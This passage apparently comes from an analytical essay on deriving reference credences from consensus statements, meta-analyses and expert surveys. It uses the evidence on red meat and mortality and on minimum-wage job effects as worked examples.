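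These rules let the link between smoking and lung cancer reach the top of the scale, because heavy smokers have many times the risk of non-smokers. The meat claim is about a much smaller effect. *Meat and meat products*, a scoping review for the Nordic nutrition recommendations of 2023, lists the NutriRECS estimate for the change that the claim describes. Across eight studies of 893,436 people, eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week was associated with a relative risk of death of 0.93 (interval 0.87 to 1.00). That effect is too small to raise the grade. The panel also declined to raise it for dose-response, citing residual confounding. So "low" was the best grade the claim could realistically get from observational studies.

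The observational studies on meat would get a grade of "low" whether cutting three servings lowers the risk of death by 5 to 7% or confounding produces the whole association. Because the grade would be the same either way, it should hardly change a credence in the claim, even if it is a sensible warning about the studies.

Nutrition researchers have built an alternative, NutriGRADE, that rates long cohort studies more generously. It gives points for good dietary measurement, freedom from industry funding, and effects as small as a relative risk of 1.2. Qian and colleagues report that, under NutriGRADE, the evidence linking red and processed meat to mortality is "moderate" and the evidence on type 2 diabetes is "high". They say that NutriGRADE still needs fine-tuning. It also has an obvious weakness as a way to settle the dispute, because nutrition researchers designed it to grade their own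 field's studies.

### The red-meat dispute

In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed processed meat as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1) and red meat as probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), based on epidemiology and laboratory evidence about mechanisms. IARC classifies hazards, so its groups reflect how sure its experts are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes at the amounts people eat. Tobacco smoke is also in Group 1, though smoking is far more dangerous than eating processed meat. IARC does not attach a number to the word "probably".

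An expert programme that regularly updates the evidence on diet and colorectal cancer also judged the evidence against both kinds of meat to be strong, according to *Meat and Human Health*, a 2021 review. But the programme lowered its rating of the evidence on red meat from "sufficient" in 2007 to "probable" in 2018, possibly because some newer meta-analyses had found no significant overall effect.

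NutriRECS published its advice on red and processed meat in October 2019. Its panel of 14 people from seven countries included three members of the public. Eleven voted to suggest that adults continue eating unprocessed red meat as they do now, and three voted for a weak recommendation to eat less. The votes on processed meat split the same way. The panel labelled both recommendations weak and the evidence low in certainty.

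Johnston and colleagues describe the evidence the panel considered. For unprocessed red meat, cohort studies with 1.4 million participants suggested that eating three fewer servings a week would mean between one and six fewer cases of heart disease, stroke or diabetes per 1,000 people over about eleven years. Studies with 2.2 million participants suggested seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime. The panel counted the difference in deaths from all causes as not statistically significant because the confidence interval for the relative risk just reached 1.00.

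"Very small" describes the effect for one person deciding what to have for dinner, the perspective the panel said it took. Across 100 million adults, seven in 1,000 would be 700,000 cancer deaths. The recommendation also depended on a review of people's preferences, which found that meat eaters like meat and mostly don't want to give it up. A weak recommendation to carry on as before combines a credence, an effect size and a judgement about what people value, so nobody can infer the credence from the recommendation alone. In Healio's *No need for adults to eat less red meat, new guidelines say* (2019), Bradley Johnston, who led the work, said the panel had based the recommendation on four reviews of harms and one of values.

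The panel went beyond its grade in one place. It compared studies of meat with studies of whole diets that happened to be low in meat, reasoning that if meat itself did the damage, the studies of meat should show the stronger association. They showed the weaker one, so the panel concluded that meat was unlikely to be a cause. This argument addresses the claim itself and is more useful for setting a credence than the word "low", but it isn't strong. A diet low in meat usually differs in many other ways, and if several of those help a little, the whole diet will show the stronger association even when meat does some harm. Johnston and colleagues concede this and allow that meat may have a very small causal effect.

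Frank Hu, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department, called the advice "very irresponsible", CBS News reported in *Is Less Red Meat Better For You?* Harvard's Nutrition Source argued in *New “guidelines” say continue red meat consumption habits, but recommendations contradict evidence* that three of the panel's own meta-analyses basically confirmed the earlier findings of harm.

Qian and colleagues, including Hu, made the most specific objections. They rejected GRADE for nutrition research, and they objected that the reviewers had downgraded the evidence on processed meat and diabetes (a relative risk of 0.78 from 14 cohorts) because results varied between studies. They argued that with samples that large, the usual tests flag variation that doesn't matter.

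They also attacked the use of the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of nearly 49,000 women that dominated the panel's trial evidence. Women on the test diet had about the same death rate as the others, with a ratio of 0.99 and an interval from 0.95 to 1.03. But the trial tested a low-fat diet, and after three years the two groups differed by only 1.4 servings of meat a week. A rough calculation supports this objection. If three fewer servings a week gave a ratio of 0.93, as the cohort studies estimated, and the effect were proportional, 1.4 fewer servings would give about 0.97. Both 0.97 and 1.00 are well inside the trial's interval, so its result is consistent with either the cohort estimate or no effect.

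The panel had already answered part of this in the guideline. Johnston and colleagues say that earlier panels reached firmer conclusions because they didn't use GRADE, didn't highlight how small the absolute effects were, and paid little attention to what people want. They grant that diet trials are hard to run, but see this as a reason to admit ignorance, not to lower the standard of evidence. CrossFit's *Backlash over meat dietary recommendations raises questions about corporate ties*, a fitness company's summary of a medical-journal article, gives some support for their caution. It cites the epidemiologist John Ioannidis for the point that associations of this kind have consistently failed to replicate in controlled trials.

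A third group tried to settle the matter with a formula. In *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues (2022) fitted a risk curve for each of six diseases, with an uncertainty interval that included the variation between studies. They then averaged the edge of the interval nearest to "no effect" (the fifth percentile for a harmful food) over the usual range of intake. They call this the burden of proof and convert it into a rating of one to five stars. Unprocessed red meat got two stars, meaning weak evidence, for colorectal cancer, breast cancer, type 2 diabetes and ischaemic heart disease, and one star, meaning no evidence of an association, for the two kinds of stroke.

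These labels sound like a victory for NutriRECS, but the arithmetic behind them doesn't. To earn a second star, the fifth percentile must lie on the harmful side of 1, so the model gives a probability of roughly 0.95 or more that the association is harmful. "Weak evidence" is the name for that. For ischaemic stroke the best estimate at 100 grams a day is a relative risk of 1.15, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.40. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the probability that the association is harmful is 0.91, and the label is "no evidence". A system that translated the stars into ordinary English, and the English into a credence, would end up far too low. (These probabilities are for an association. Confounding that affects every cohort in the same direction would still be in them.)

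### What the ratings imply for the meat claim

The later panels all had much the same cohort studies available to them. The figure closest to the meat claim is the relative risk of 0.93 (interval 0.87 to 1.00). Taken at face value as a causal effect, it gives a credence of 0.98 in the weak version (any reduction in the risk of death) and 0.73 in the strong version (a reduction of at least 5%).

Nobody should take the estimate at face value, and most of the dispute is about how far to discount it for confounding. Suppose a critic of NutriRECS thinks confounding could push the estimate either way, typically by about 3%. Her credences are 0.94 and 0.68. A sympathiser thinks the healthier habits of people who eat less meat produce a difference of about 6% on their own, with the same uncertainty around that figure. His credences are 0.61 and 0.20. The bias figures are invented, but they show how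 two people can accept every study and calculation and still disagree this much. Neither the panel nor its critics published a figure for the bias, though outsiders need that number most.

| Statement | What the experts rated | Verdict on red meat | Implied credence in the meat claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Whether it can cause cancer | Probably carcinogenic | Raises the weak version, barely affects the strong one |
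| Johnston and colleagues | Certainty of evidence, and what to advise | Low certainty; continue as before (11–3) | Weak version near 0.6 or lower; strong version unlikely |
| Qian and colleagues | Strength of nutritional evidence | Moderate for mortality | Both versions likely, the weak one very likely |
| Lescinsky and colleagues | Association with six diseases | Two stars for four, one star for two | Weak version likely; no rating for death itself |

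IARC's verdict adds little support to the strong version because bowel cancer, the main cancer in question, causes only a small share of deaths. If that share were 2%, and eating less red meat prevented a fifth of those deaths, total deaths would fall by 0.4%. The weak version would then be true, unless the benefits of eating meat offset the reduction, but the strong version would be about as likely as before.

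A reference credence taken from these statements would therefore have to run from about 0.6 to 0.95 for the weak version and from 0.2 to 0.7 for the strong one. The first range is narrow enough that an answer could say eating less red meat probably lowers the risk of early death at least slightly. The second range gives readers very little information. Later grades haven't narrowed it, and *How to Keep the Balance between Red and Processed Meat Intake*, a 2023 meta-analysis, again used GRADE and rated the evidence on red meat and mortality "very low".

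### Official guidelines and open letters

The US government revises its *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* every five years. An outside committee of scientists first reviews the evidence, but the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services write the guidelines and need not follow the committee. For the 2025–2030 edition, published in January 2026, the committee advised eating less red and processed meat and more beans, peas and lentils. The departments instead told people to eat protein at every meal and counted red meat among the good sources. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutrition researcher, still suggests no more than one serving of red meat a week, according to the Harvard Chan School's *Despite new dietary guidelines, experts encourage limiting red meat, full-fat dairy*. The 2015 edition advised a limit of about one serving of red meat a day, including processed meat.

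An AI system that took its credence from "the current official guideline" would have changed its answer on meat in January 2026, though no new study had made the meat claim less likely. A guideline is advice, which can change because officials weigh protein, cost or farming differently. When a government publishes both a scientific committee's report and its own guidelines, the committee's report is the better source for a credence. The guidelines may be the better source when a user wants to know what the government recommends.

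Economists have no standing panel on the minimum wage, so open letters partly fill that role. The 2019 letter reporting little or no job loss from modest increases came from the Economic Policy Institute, and its signatories included Daron Acemoglu, David Cutler and Emmanuel Saez as well as Deaton and Diamond, as Neumark notes. In 2014, hundreds of economists signed a letter supporting a proposed federal minimum of $10.10 and hundreds signed one opposing it, with Nobel laureates on both lists.

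Counting the names would be a mistake. Nobody knows how many economists the organisers asked or how many declined, so 600 signatures against 500 doesn't mean that 55% of economists are on one side. Signatories also endorse a policy and a summary of the evidence together, and someone who likes the policy may overlook small disagreements with the summary.

The summaries may not conflict. Economists who sign a letter describing "little or no" job loss are mostly rejecting the strong version of the jobs claim, while those who sign a letter warning of lost jobs are accepting the weak version. The two economists in Section 2 could have signed opposite letters despite their identical credences. A system can infer from the letters only that many qualified people reject the strong version for modest increases, and that many others think some jobs would be lost.

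### When to take the credence from a consensus statement

Consensus statements have advantages over the other sources. Named people sign them and risk their reputations by doing so. IPCC authors must give what the panel calls a traceable account, a description in the chapter of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each finding. NutriRECS registered its methods in advance and published a split vote that it could have left out, which is why critics can fault the panel in such detail. An AI developer that adopts a panel's figure also keeps its own opinions out of the answer, and users with opposing politics can look up the same page.

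Consensus statements are slow to produce, however. NutriRECS searched for studies until mid-2018 and published in late 2019, which is fast for a large assessment. The IPCC's last volume on physical science dates from 2021. Expert review of the first draft of the next one closed on 2 October 2026, and that was the first of several review stages (IPCC, 2026). Politics can add to the delay. Governments hoped to agree on a workplan for the new assessment at an October 2025 session, but the talks were long and difficult, with mixed results, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025).

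Hidden dissent damages a reference credence more than slowness does, because readers can tell from a statement's date that it may be old but cannot tell from a smooth sentence that the panel was divided. If the IPCC published the private assessments that Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest its authors write down, outsiders could see both the spread of opinion and how much the discussion had changed it.

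A system should take its reference credence from a consensus statement when three conditions hold. First, the statement covers the claim as worded, with the same outcome and a similar population. Second, it gives a probability, or a term with a published numerical meaning. Third, no comparably qualified group has reached a clearly different degree of confidence from much the same evidence. The system should then use the panel's whole range and check whether newer evidence would push the credence outside it. For example, if a panel called a claim "likely" and its members' credence was about 0.8, new evidence that lowered the log-odds by 1 would reduce that credence to 0.60, and "likely" would no longer fit.

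The climate-sensitivity finding meets all three conditions. The meat claim fails the second and third, and the jobs claim has no official statement to test. For claims like these, the panels' reports are still worth reading to see which studies the panels included and which biases worried them, but the reference credence has to come from another source.

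## Meta-analyses as the source

Nobody has agreed what probability "low certainty" stands for, but simple arithmetic can turn an estimate with a margin of error into a probability. A meta-analysis produces such an estimate from many studies, so it is the obvious source for a credence in the jobs claim. But the result depends heavily on which studies the reviewer includes, what those studies measure and how the reviewer sums them up.

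### Combining the studies

Suppose several studies each report an estimate yᵢ of the own-wage elasticity and a standard error sᵢ, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true value because of chance in sampling alone. If every study measured the same true elasticity, the best average would weight each one by 1/sᵢ², so a study with half the standard error of another would count four times as much.

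But states, periods and groups of workers differ, so a random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each setting has its own true elasticity. These true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The heterogeneity is τ, and it enters every weight:

- weight of study i: wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)
- pooled mean: μ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ
- standard error of the pooled mean: SE = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

The analyst must estimate τ from the studies. A common method compares the scatter of the estimates with the scatter expected from sampling error alone. Let vᵢ = 1/sᵢ², let m be the average of the estimates weighted by vᵢ, and let Q = Σvᵢ(yᵢ − m)². With k studies and no heterogeneity, Q would be about k − 1. Any excess counts as real variation, and τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σvᵢ − Σvᵢ²/Σvᵢ), or zero if that is negative.

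Here is the method applied to three invented studies:

| Study | Estimate | Standard error | Weight if τ = 0 | Weight with estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.20 | 5% | 20% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.05 | 76% | 44% |
| C | +0.10 | 0.10 | 19% | 36% |

Q is 7.8, where chance alone would give about 2, so τ is 0.17. Allowing for this variation between studies moves the pooled mean from −0.08 to −0.11 and raises its standard error from 0.04 to 0.12. Study B no longer dominates, because it covers only one setting, however precisely. Study A, the least precise, gets about four times its earlier weight. This matters later because imprecise studies are also the most likely to be published only when their results look striking.

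### From a pooled estimate to a credence

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The credence that the average effect is below some value c is Φ((c − μ̂)/SE). The credence that the effect in a new place is below c is Φ((c − μ̂)/√(SE² + τ²)), because the effect varies from place to place. Both formulas assume the reader had no leaning before seeing the studies.

Suppose a meta-analysis gives a pooled elasticity of −0.13, with an illustrative standard error of 0.04 and between-study standard deviation of 0.25. The credence that the average effect is negative is then about 0.999, and the credence that it is below −0.4 is practically zero. The credence that the effect will be negative in the next state to raise its minimum wage is only about 0.70, and the credence that it will be below −0.4 there is about 0.14. A system that gave the 0.999 figure to a café owner asking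 about her own state would badly mislead her, even though all four figures come from the same meta-analysis.

The 0.999 is also too high for the average effect. The standard error shrinks as studies accumulate because the formula assumes that their errors are independent, but minimum-wage studies reuse the same government employment records and the same few dozen state increases. If the studies contained only a quarter as much independent information as the formula assumes, the standard error would double and the credence would fall to 0.95. A bias common to all the studies would lower it further. With a shared error of typically 0.15 in either direction, about what separated the competent teams in Section 2's example, the credence in an average job loss is 0.80. No statistic computed from the studies alone can measure that shared error, so somebody has to judge how big it might be and state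 that judgement openly.

### Two reviews of one literature

The −0.13 is the median own-wage elasticity that Dube and Zipperer reported in 2024 for 72 studies published in academic journals. Their collection had grown to 78 such studies by version 2025.9.1. If the new studies were simply added to the old ones, the median moved by at most three places in the ranking, so −0.13 is probably still close.

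They conclude that job losses cancel about 13% of the earnings workers would otherwise gain. In 71% of the published studies, the estimated elasticity was above −0.4.

Neumark and Shirley instead asked what share of the estimates is negative. They argue that a standard meta-analysis misrepresents this literature because it collects every estimate in every paper, including ones that authors print only to show why they are wrong. So they looked for each paper's preferred estimate, then emailed authors about 57 papers to ask which number best captured the core conclusion. Authors replied for 48 of them, and Neumark and Shirley used those choices in place of their own. The pair's original picks had been slightly more positive on average, which is some evidence that they weren't favouring estimates that showed job loss. In the final data, 79.2% of the estimates are negative, and 53.8% are negative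 and statistically significant at the 10% level.

Both reviews can be accurate, because the sign of an effect doesn't determine its size. If 79 estimates out of 100 were −0.05 and the rest were +0.05, a large majority would be negative and the effect would be tiny. Neumark and Shirley's number can't be used directly as a credence, because the same share of negative estimates can arise in situations that call for different credences. Suppose the true elasticity were exactly −0.1 everywhere and every study had a standard error of 0.12. About 80% of the estimates would be negative, and the rest would be positive only because of sampling error, so anyone who pooled a hundred independent estimates ought to be almost certain of job loss. If instead every study were perfectly precise and 80% of states really lost jobs, the share of negative estimates would be the same, but the credence for a new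 state would be 0.8.

Their case against averaging is more serious. A rise in the minimum wage affects many workers in one state and few in another, so averaging the resulting changes in employment combines effects that aren't comparable. Dube and Zipperer address this by dividing the change in employment by the change in pay, but differences in period, industry and research design still contribute to the heterogeneity.

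The choice of summary also accounts for some of the gap. Neumark and Shirley's 79.2% is the share of estimates, not papers, that show job losses, and some papers contribute several estimates. Dube and Zipperer's mean is −0.25, almost twice their median, because a minority of studies found very large losses. With the same standard error and heterogeneity as before, using the mean instead of the median doubles the credence that a new state's elasticity is below −0.4, from 0.14 to 0.28. The spread of the published estimates also gives a rough check on the heterogeneity. If 29% of a bell curve centred on −0.13 lies below −0.4, its standard deviation is about 0.49. Some of that spread is sampling error, so a heterogeneity of 0.25 amounts to treating roughly a quarter of the variance as real.

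The sharpest disagreement is over which workers to study. The jobs claim covers everyone whose pay the rise lifts, and Dube and Zipperer's median for the 21 published studies of broad low-wage groups is +0.02. But Neumark and Shirley find stronger evidence of job loss in studies of directly affected workers than in other studies. The two groups overlap but aren't identical, because "directly affected" usually means workers who earned less than the new minimum before it took effect, while "broad" may include people who earned a little more.

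### The exchange of 2026

Both reviews take each study's result as given. In June 2026, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez instead re-examined two of the most influential studies that find no job loss: a 2019 paper by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer, and Dube and Lindner's 2024 chapter. Both use event studies, in which economists treat each increase in a state's minimum wage as an event, compare that state with states that did not change theirs, follow all of them for a fixed number of years, and average the results across events.

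The 2019 paper covers 138 minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016, from three years before each one to five years after. It sorts jobs by pay, from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. Jobs amounting to about 1.7% of total employment disappeared below the new minimum, and almost exactly as many appeared just above it. So the increases seemed to raise pay without reducing the number of jobs.

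Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reproduce that result and then change the choices behind it. The 2019 paper divided employment by each state's current population. If a higher minimum wage makes people leave, jobs and population fall together and the ratio may not change. With population held constant, the change in total employment goes from −0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, to −0.6%. If each minimum-wage increase also counts equally, instead of in proportion to the state's population, the loss is 1.3%.

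That last figure is surprisingly large for increases that averaged about 10%. Almost two-thirds of it comes from jobs that paid at least $5 more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez point to earlier research in which higher minimums made some firms close, which eliminates their better-paid jobs too. But the same pattern would appear if the states that raised their minimum were growing more slowly than the others for an unrelated reason, such as expensive housing. Their estimate that population fell by 0.8–1.0% fits either explanation, and it holds only when all increases count equally. When they are weighted by population, the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether population fell.

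City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a newsletter from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, asks whether many people move away when the minimum wage rises. It also reports that prominent criticisms of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's paper appeared on Dube's X feed, and that the economist Jonathan Roth suspects a bigger problem with trends that began before the increases. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find declines before the increases in some of their charts. They attribute these to states that raise their minimum repeatedly, so that losses from one increase show up as a decline before the next. When they keep only the 80 of 138 increases that are at least five years apart, the early declines disappear and the losses get larger.

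Restaurants give a cleaner comparison because a state minimum wage increase clearly raises restaurant pay. Across the whole economy, it barely changes average pay, so dividing by that change produces meaningless estimates, such as an elasticity of −5 with a standard error of 11. The table takes the restaurant estimates at face value and converts each one into credences.

| Comparison | Jobs counted | Weighting | Elasticity (standard error) | Credence below 0 | Credence below −0.4 |
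|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dube and Lindner's 60 increases | Per resident | By population | −0.03 (0.16) | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| The same 60 | Per resident | Equal | −0.38 (0.16) | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| The same, without California and New York | Per resident | By population | −0.43 (0.14) | Over 0.99 | 0.59 |
| The 2019 paper's 138 increases | Per resident | By population | −0.57 (0.28) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| The same 138 | Population held constant | By population | −0.86 (0.28) | Over 0.99 | 0.95 |
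| Dube's 30 states against 20 | Per resident | By population | +0.03 (about 0.22) | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The first and fourth rows use the same industry, government records, way of counting jobs and weighting, yet they differ by more than half a point. The main remaining differences are which increases count as events and how long the economists follow them. Dube and Lindner stop following a state just before the next federal increase, which keeps federal policy out of the estimate. But this leaves only 18 of their 60 increases with the full six years of data, so the first years, when losses may not have built up yet, have the most influence.

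Removing California and New York changes the third row just as much. City Journal suggests that these states are rich enough for a high minimum wage to matter less there. That doesn't fit the numbers well, because restaurant pay rose by 3.1% with the two states included and by 2.4% without them. Section 2 defined the jobs claim as an average over increases, which favours weighting each increase equally. If a user wants to know what happened to the typical affected worker, population weights are better.

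The last row comes from Dube (2026), *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, which compares 30 states that raised their minimum wage after 2013 with 20 that stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2025 the average minimum in the first group was $14.44. Between 2013 and 2023–2025, average restaurant pay grew 7.7% more in those states than in the others, and restaurant jobs per resident grew 0.3% more, give or take 3.3%. Dube also compared neighbouring counties across state borders (pay up 4.2%, jobs down 0.5%), and compared the 30 states with an artificial comparison group built from the other 20 (pay up 7.2%, jobs down 0.6%). The results were similar in the 12 of the 30 states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024.

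The agreement among the three designs is reassuring, but the margins of error are wide. In the border comparison, the margin on jobs is 3.2 points and pay rose by only 4.2%, so an elasticity of −0.88 is inside the interval. Dube himself notes that the data can't show effects on hours or on particular groups of workers. The comparison also can't settle Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's objections, because it divides jobs by residents and weights states by population, the two choices they dispute. The minimum wage increases were also much bigger than the 10–25% in the jobs claim.

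Other studies from 2026 are also split. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube estimates an elasticity of −0.19 with a conventional comparison and −0.04 with a reweighted one. Across 32 specifications, his estimates run from −0.29 to +0.26. Melo, Neumark and colleagues (2026) study the same policy in *We've Got You Covered*, using data on individual establishments. Neumark and Wohl (2026), in *Do Minimum Wages Help Workers in Poor and Low-Income Families?*, used a census survey covering 2003 to 2016. According to Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds* (2026), they found that low-wage workers became less likely to stay employed. This doesn't quite test the jobs claim, since new hires can replace people who leave.

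A meta-analysis would add each of these papers as one more row. That is reasonable for a new study of a new policy, but not for Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's paper, which criticises a method that other studies share. Pooling the results can't show whether they are right about dividing by population. If they are, every row calculated that way needs correcting, and if they aren't, their own row should get little weight.

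### Studies that never reach print

Published studies are not a random sample of the studies economists run. Standard theory predicts job losses, so an author who found gains may have doubted the result and dropped it, or a journal may have rejected it. This is publication bias, and it would make the pooled estimate too negative. The bias could also make the estimate not negative enough if journals came to favor surprising findings of no effect. Dube and Zipperer report that estimates published since 2010 tend to be closer to zero, which could reflect better methods or a change in what journals like to publish.

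One correction for selective publication uses the relationship between studies' estimates and their standard errors. Without selection, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the same average as precise ones. If imprecise studies are published only when they show big losses, their estimates will be more negative. The analyst fits the line yᵢ = b₀ + b₁sᵢ, where yᵢ is a study's estimate and sᵢ its standard error, and takes b₀, the predicted estimate at a standard error of zero, as the corrected effect. Suppose three studies with standard errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 report −0.07, −0.12 and −0.27. Their simple average is −0.15, but b₀ is only −0.02.

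Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley applied this kind of correction to the minimum-wage literature in 2009 and concluded that little or no job loss remained. But their data were elasticities with respect to the minimum wage itself, and Dube and Zipperer object that pooling those can show the direction of the effect but not a meaningful size. The correction can also mislead when imprecise studies cover different workers. For example, a study of teenagers in one state may be less precise, but its more negative estimate may still be correct for that group.

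Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy proposed another correction and used minimum-wage studies as one of their test cases. They estimate how much more likely a result is to be published if it is statistically significant or has the expected sign, then reweight the published results to undo that selection. The method depends on modeling the form of the selection correctly and assumes that the standard errors are accurate.

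Neumark and Shirley's counts allow a rough test of how strong selection would have to be to explain their results if the true effect were zero everywhere. By luck, about 5% of all estimates would be negative and significant at the 10% level, and 45% would be negative and not significant. In their data the shares are 53.8% and 25.4%. To produce that ratio, journals would have to publish significant estimates of job loss about 19 times as readily as insignificant ones. Selection that strong seems unlikely on its own, though much weaker selection would be enough if the standard errors were understated.

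Even a smaller correction for selection, one that halved the pooled elasticity to −0.065 and raised its standard error to 0.06, would lower the credence that the average effect is negative from 0.999 to 0.86. The credence that the effect in a new state is negative would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. It is better to prevent selection by fixing the analysis before the data arrive. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes on Hours* (2026) partly did this for increases between 2011 and 2019. Large increases cut the working week of people with little experience and education by just under an hour, while the effect of smaller ones was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that some heterogeneity comes from the size of the increase, which an answer about a moderate rise could take into account.

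### How the Congressional Budget Office uses the literature

The US Congressional Budget Office, which assesses the effects of proposed laws for Congress, has to use this literature to estimate effects on the number of jobs. Dube and Zipperer report that its 2019 analysis used a weighted average of own-wage elasticities from existing research. The Office warned that scaling job losses to the legal minimum wage, as many studies do, can give misleading estimates.

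The change in jobs equals the number of affected workers, times the percentage rise in their average pay, times the elasticity. If a law would raise the pay of a million workers by 10% on average, an elasticity of −0.13 implies 13,000 lost jobs. With the illustrative figures from earlier, the effect in one new place would have about a two-thirds chance of lying between 38,000 jobs lost and 12,000 gained. That range includes zero, but the credence in some job loss is still 0.70, which is higher than even odds.

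Under a national law, every state raises its minimum together, so state deviations from the average effect partly cancel. Uncertainty about the average then matters more than the variation around it, and the same arithmetic gives a range of only 9,000 to 17,000 lost jobs. But that range ignores shared bias, and a high national minimum would reach much further up the pay scale in low-wage states than most of the increases economists have studied. Publishing a range also requires forecasting what wages would have been without the law and choosing how to weight the studies. The Office's approach is a good model for an AI system in one respect, because it publishes a range of outcomes that readers can compare with their own assumptions.

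### When a meta-analysis should set the reference credence

The credence depends on which defensible summary goes into the formula. Each row below uses a heterogeneity of 0.25. The illustrative standard errors are 0.04 for the first two rows, 0.07 for the smaller set of broad studies and 0.06 for the corrected estimate.

| Summary of the literature | Average effect below 0 | New state below 0 | New state below −0.4 |
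|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 72 published studies, −0.13 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the same studies, −0.25 | Over 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Median of 21 studies of broad low-wage groups, +0.02 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Median halved for publication bias, −0.065 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The credences for a new state differ much less than those for the average effect, because real variation between states outweighs most of the disagreement about the average. The café owner can therefore get a more useful answer than the economists can. The chance of some job loss in her state is between a half and five-sixths, and the chance of a loss beyond the −0.4 line is probably below 0.3. The upper figure would need to rise if Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's restaurant estimates survive scrutiny and apply to other industries.

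A meta-analysis should set the reference credence when it pools the quantity in the claim, when the rival camps' rules for admitting studies lead to similar credences, and when the studies don't share a serious bias that nobody has measured. A claim about a drug with many randomised trials of the same outcome can meet all three conditions. The meat claim fails the third, because pooling more cohorts doesn't remove the bias caused by the healthier habits of people who eat less meat. The jobs claim fails the second for the average effect. It comes closer to meeting it for a single state, where a meta-analysis can supply a range but not a single number.

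Anyone who uses a meta-analysis this way should publish the pooled mean, its standard error, τ, the version and date of the collection, and the rule for including studies. They should also report the credence under the rival rule, the credence after a correction for publication bias, and how much shared error they allowed for. The allowance for shared error is a judgement, and it lowered the credence for the average effect from 0.999 to 0.80.

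## Expert surveys as the source

The allowance for shared error in a meta-analysis is a matter of judgement, and one person's judgement is a weak basis for an answer that millions of people will read. An expert survey collects many. Each expert answers alone, so nobody has to compromise on wording, and the organisers can publish the whole spread of answers, including the dissent that a consensus statement tends to hide. Economists have had a well-known survey like this since 2011, and it has covered the minimum wage at least three times. Its results are hard to turn into a credence, mostly because of the questions the organisers asked.

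### The Chicago panel

The University of Chicago's business school set up the panel at its Initiative on Global Markets, so older articles call it the IGM panel. The school's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets now runs it. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes three current panels of senior faculty at elite universities in the United States and Europe.

The organisers choose the members rather than drawing them at random. In their original statement, reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011), they said they wanted distinguished economists with a keen interest in public policy, from the main branches of the subject and different parts of the country, including Democrats, Republicans and independents. The members came from seven universities, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.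 The organisers also argued that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a wider population if the sample is representative, but senior professors at seven elite universities are not representative of American economists. Nor were they chosen for having studied low-wage work.

For each statement, a member chooses "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "no opinion", then rates their confidence on a scale up to 10. "Uncertain" is meant for an expert who finds the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" for one who feels unqualified to vote. The center publishes the raw percentages, the percentages weighted by confidence, and each member's vote and comments under their name.

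Separating doubt about the evidence from ignorance of the subject is a good idea, but the confidence rating makes the two hard to tell apart again. *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015* (elidourado, 2015) lists the individual votes. On a statement about tax incentives for firms, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 9, and Abhijit Banerjee of MIT answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 1. Hoynes may have been nearly sure that the research doesn't settle the question, while Banerjee may have had hardly any view of it. If so, they disagreed about the state of the evidence, but the raw percentages count their votes as identical.

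### Three polls on the minimum wage

The table shows the share of the whole US panel that chose each answer, counting "strongly agree" as "agree" and "strongly disagree" as "disagree". The other members had no opinion or didn't answer.

| Year | Federal minimum in the statement | Effect to judge | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 | It "would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment" | 34% | 24% | 32% |
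| 2015 | $15, reached gradually by 2020 | The employment rate for low-wage workers "will be substantially lower" than otherwise | 26% | Nearly 40% | 24% |
| 2021 | $15 | It "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states" | 45% | 33% | 14% |

The 2013 figures come from the Clark Center. The 2015 figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, except the share who were uncertain, which comes from an article by Chicago Booth. The 2021 figures come from *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which opposes minimum wages. The 2021 poll appears to be the panel's latest on the minimum wage. The newest polls on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page cover matters such as Social Security, defence procurement and city-run grocery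 stores.

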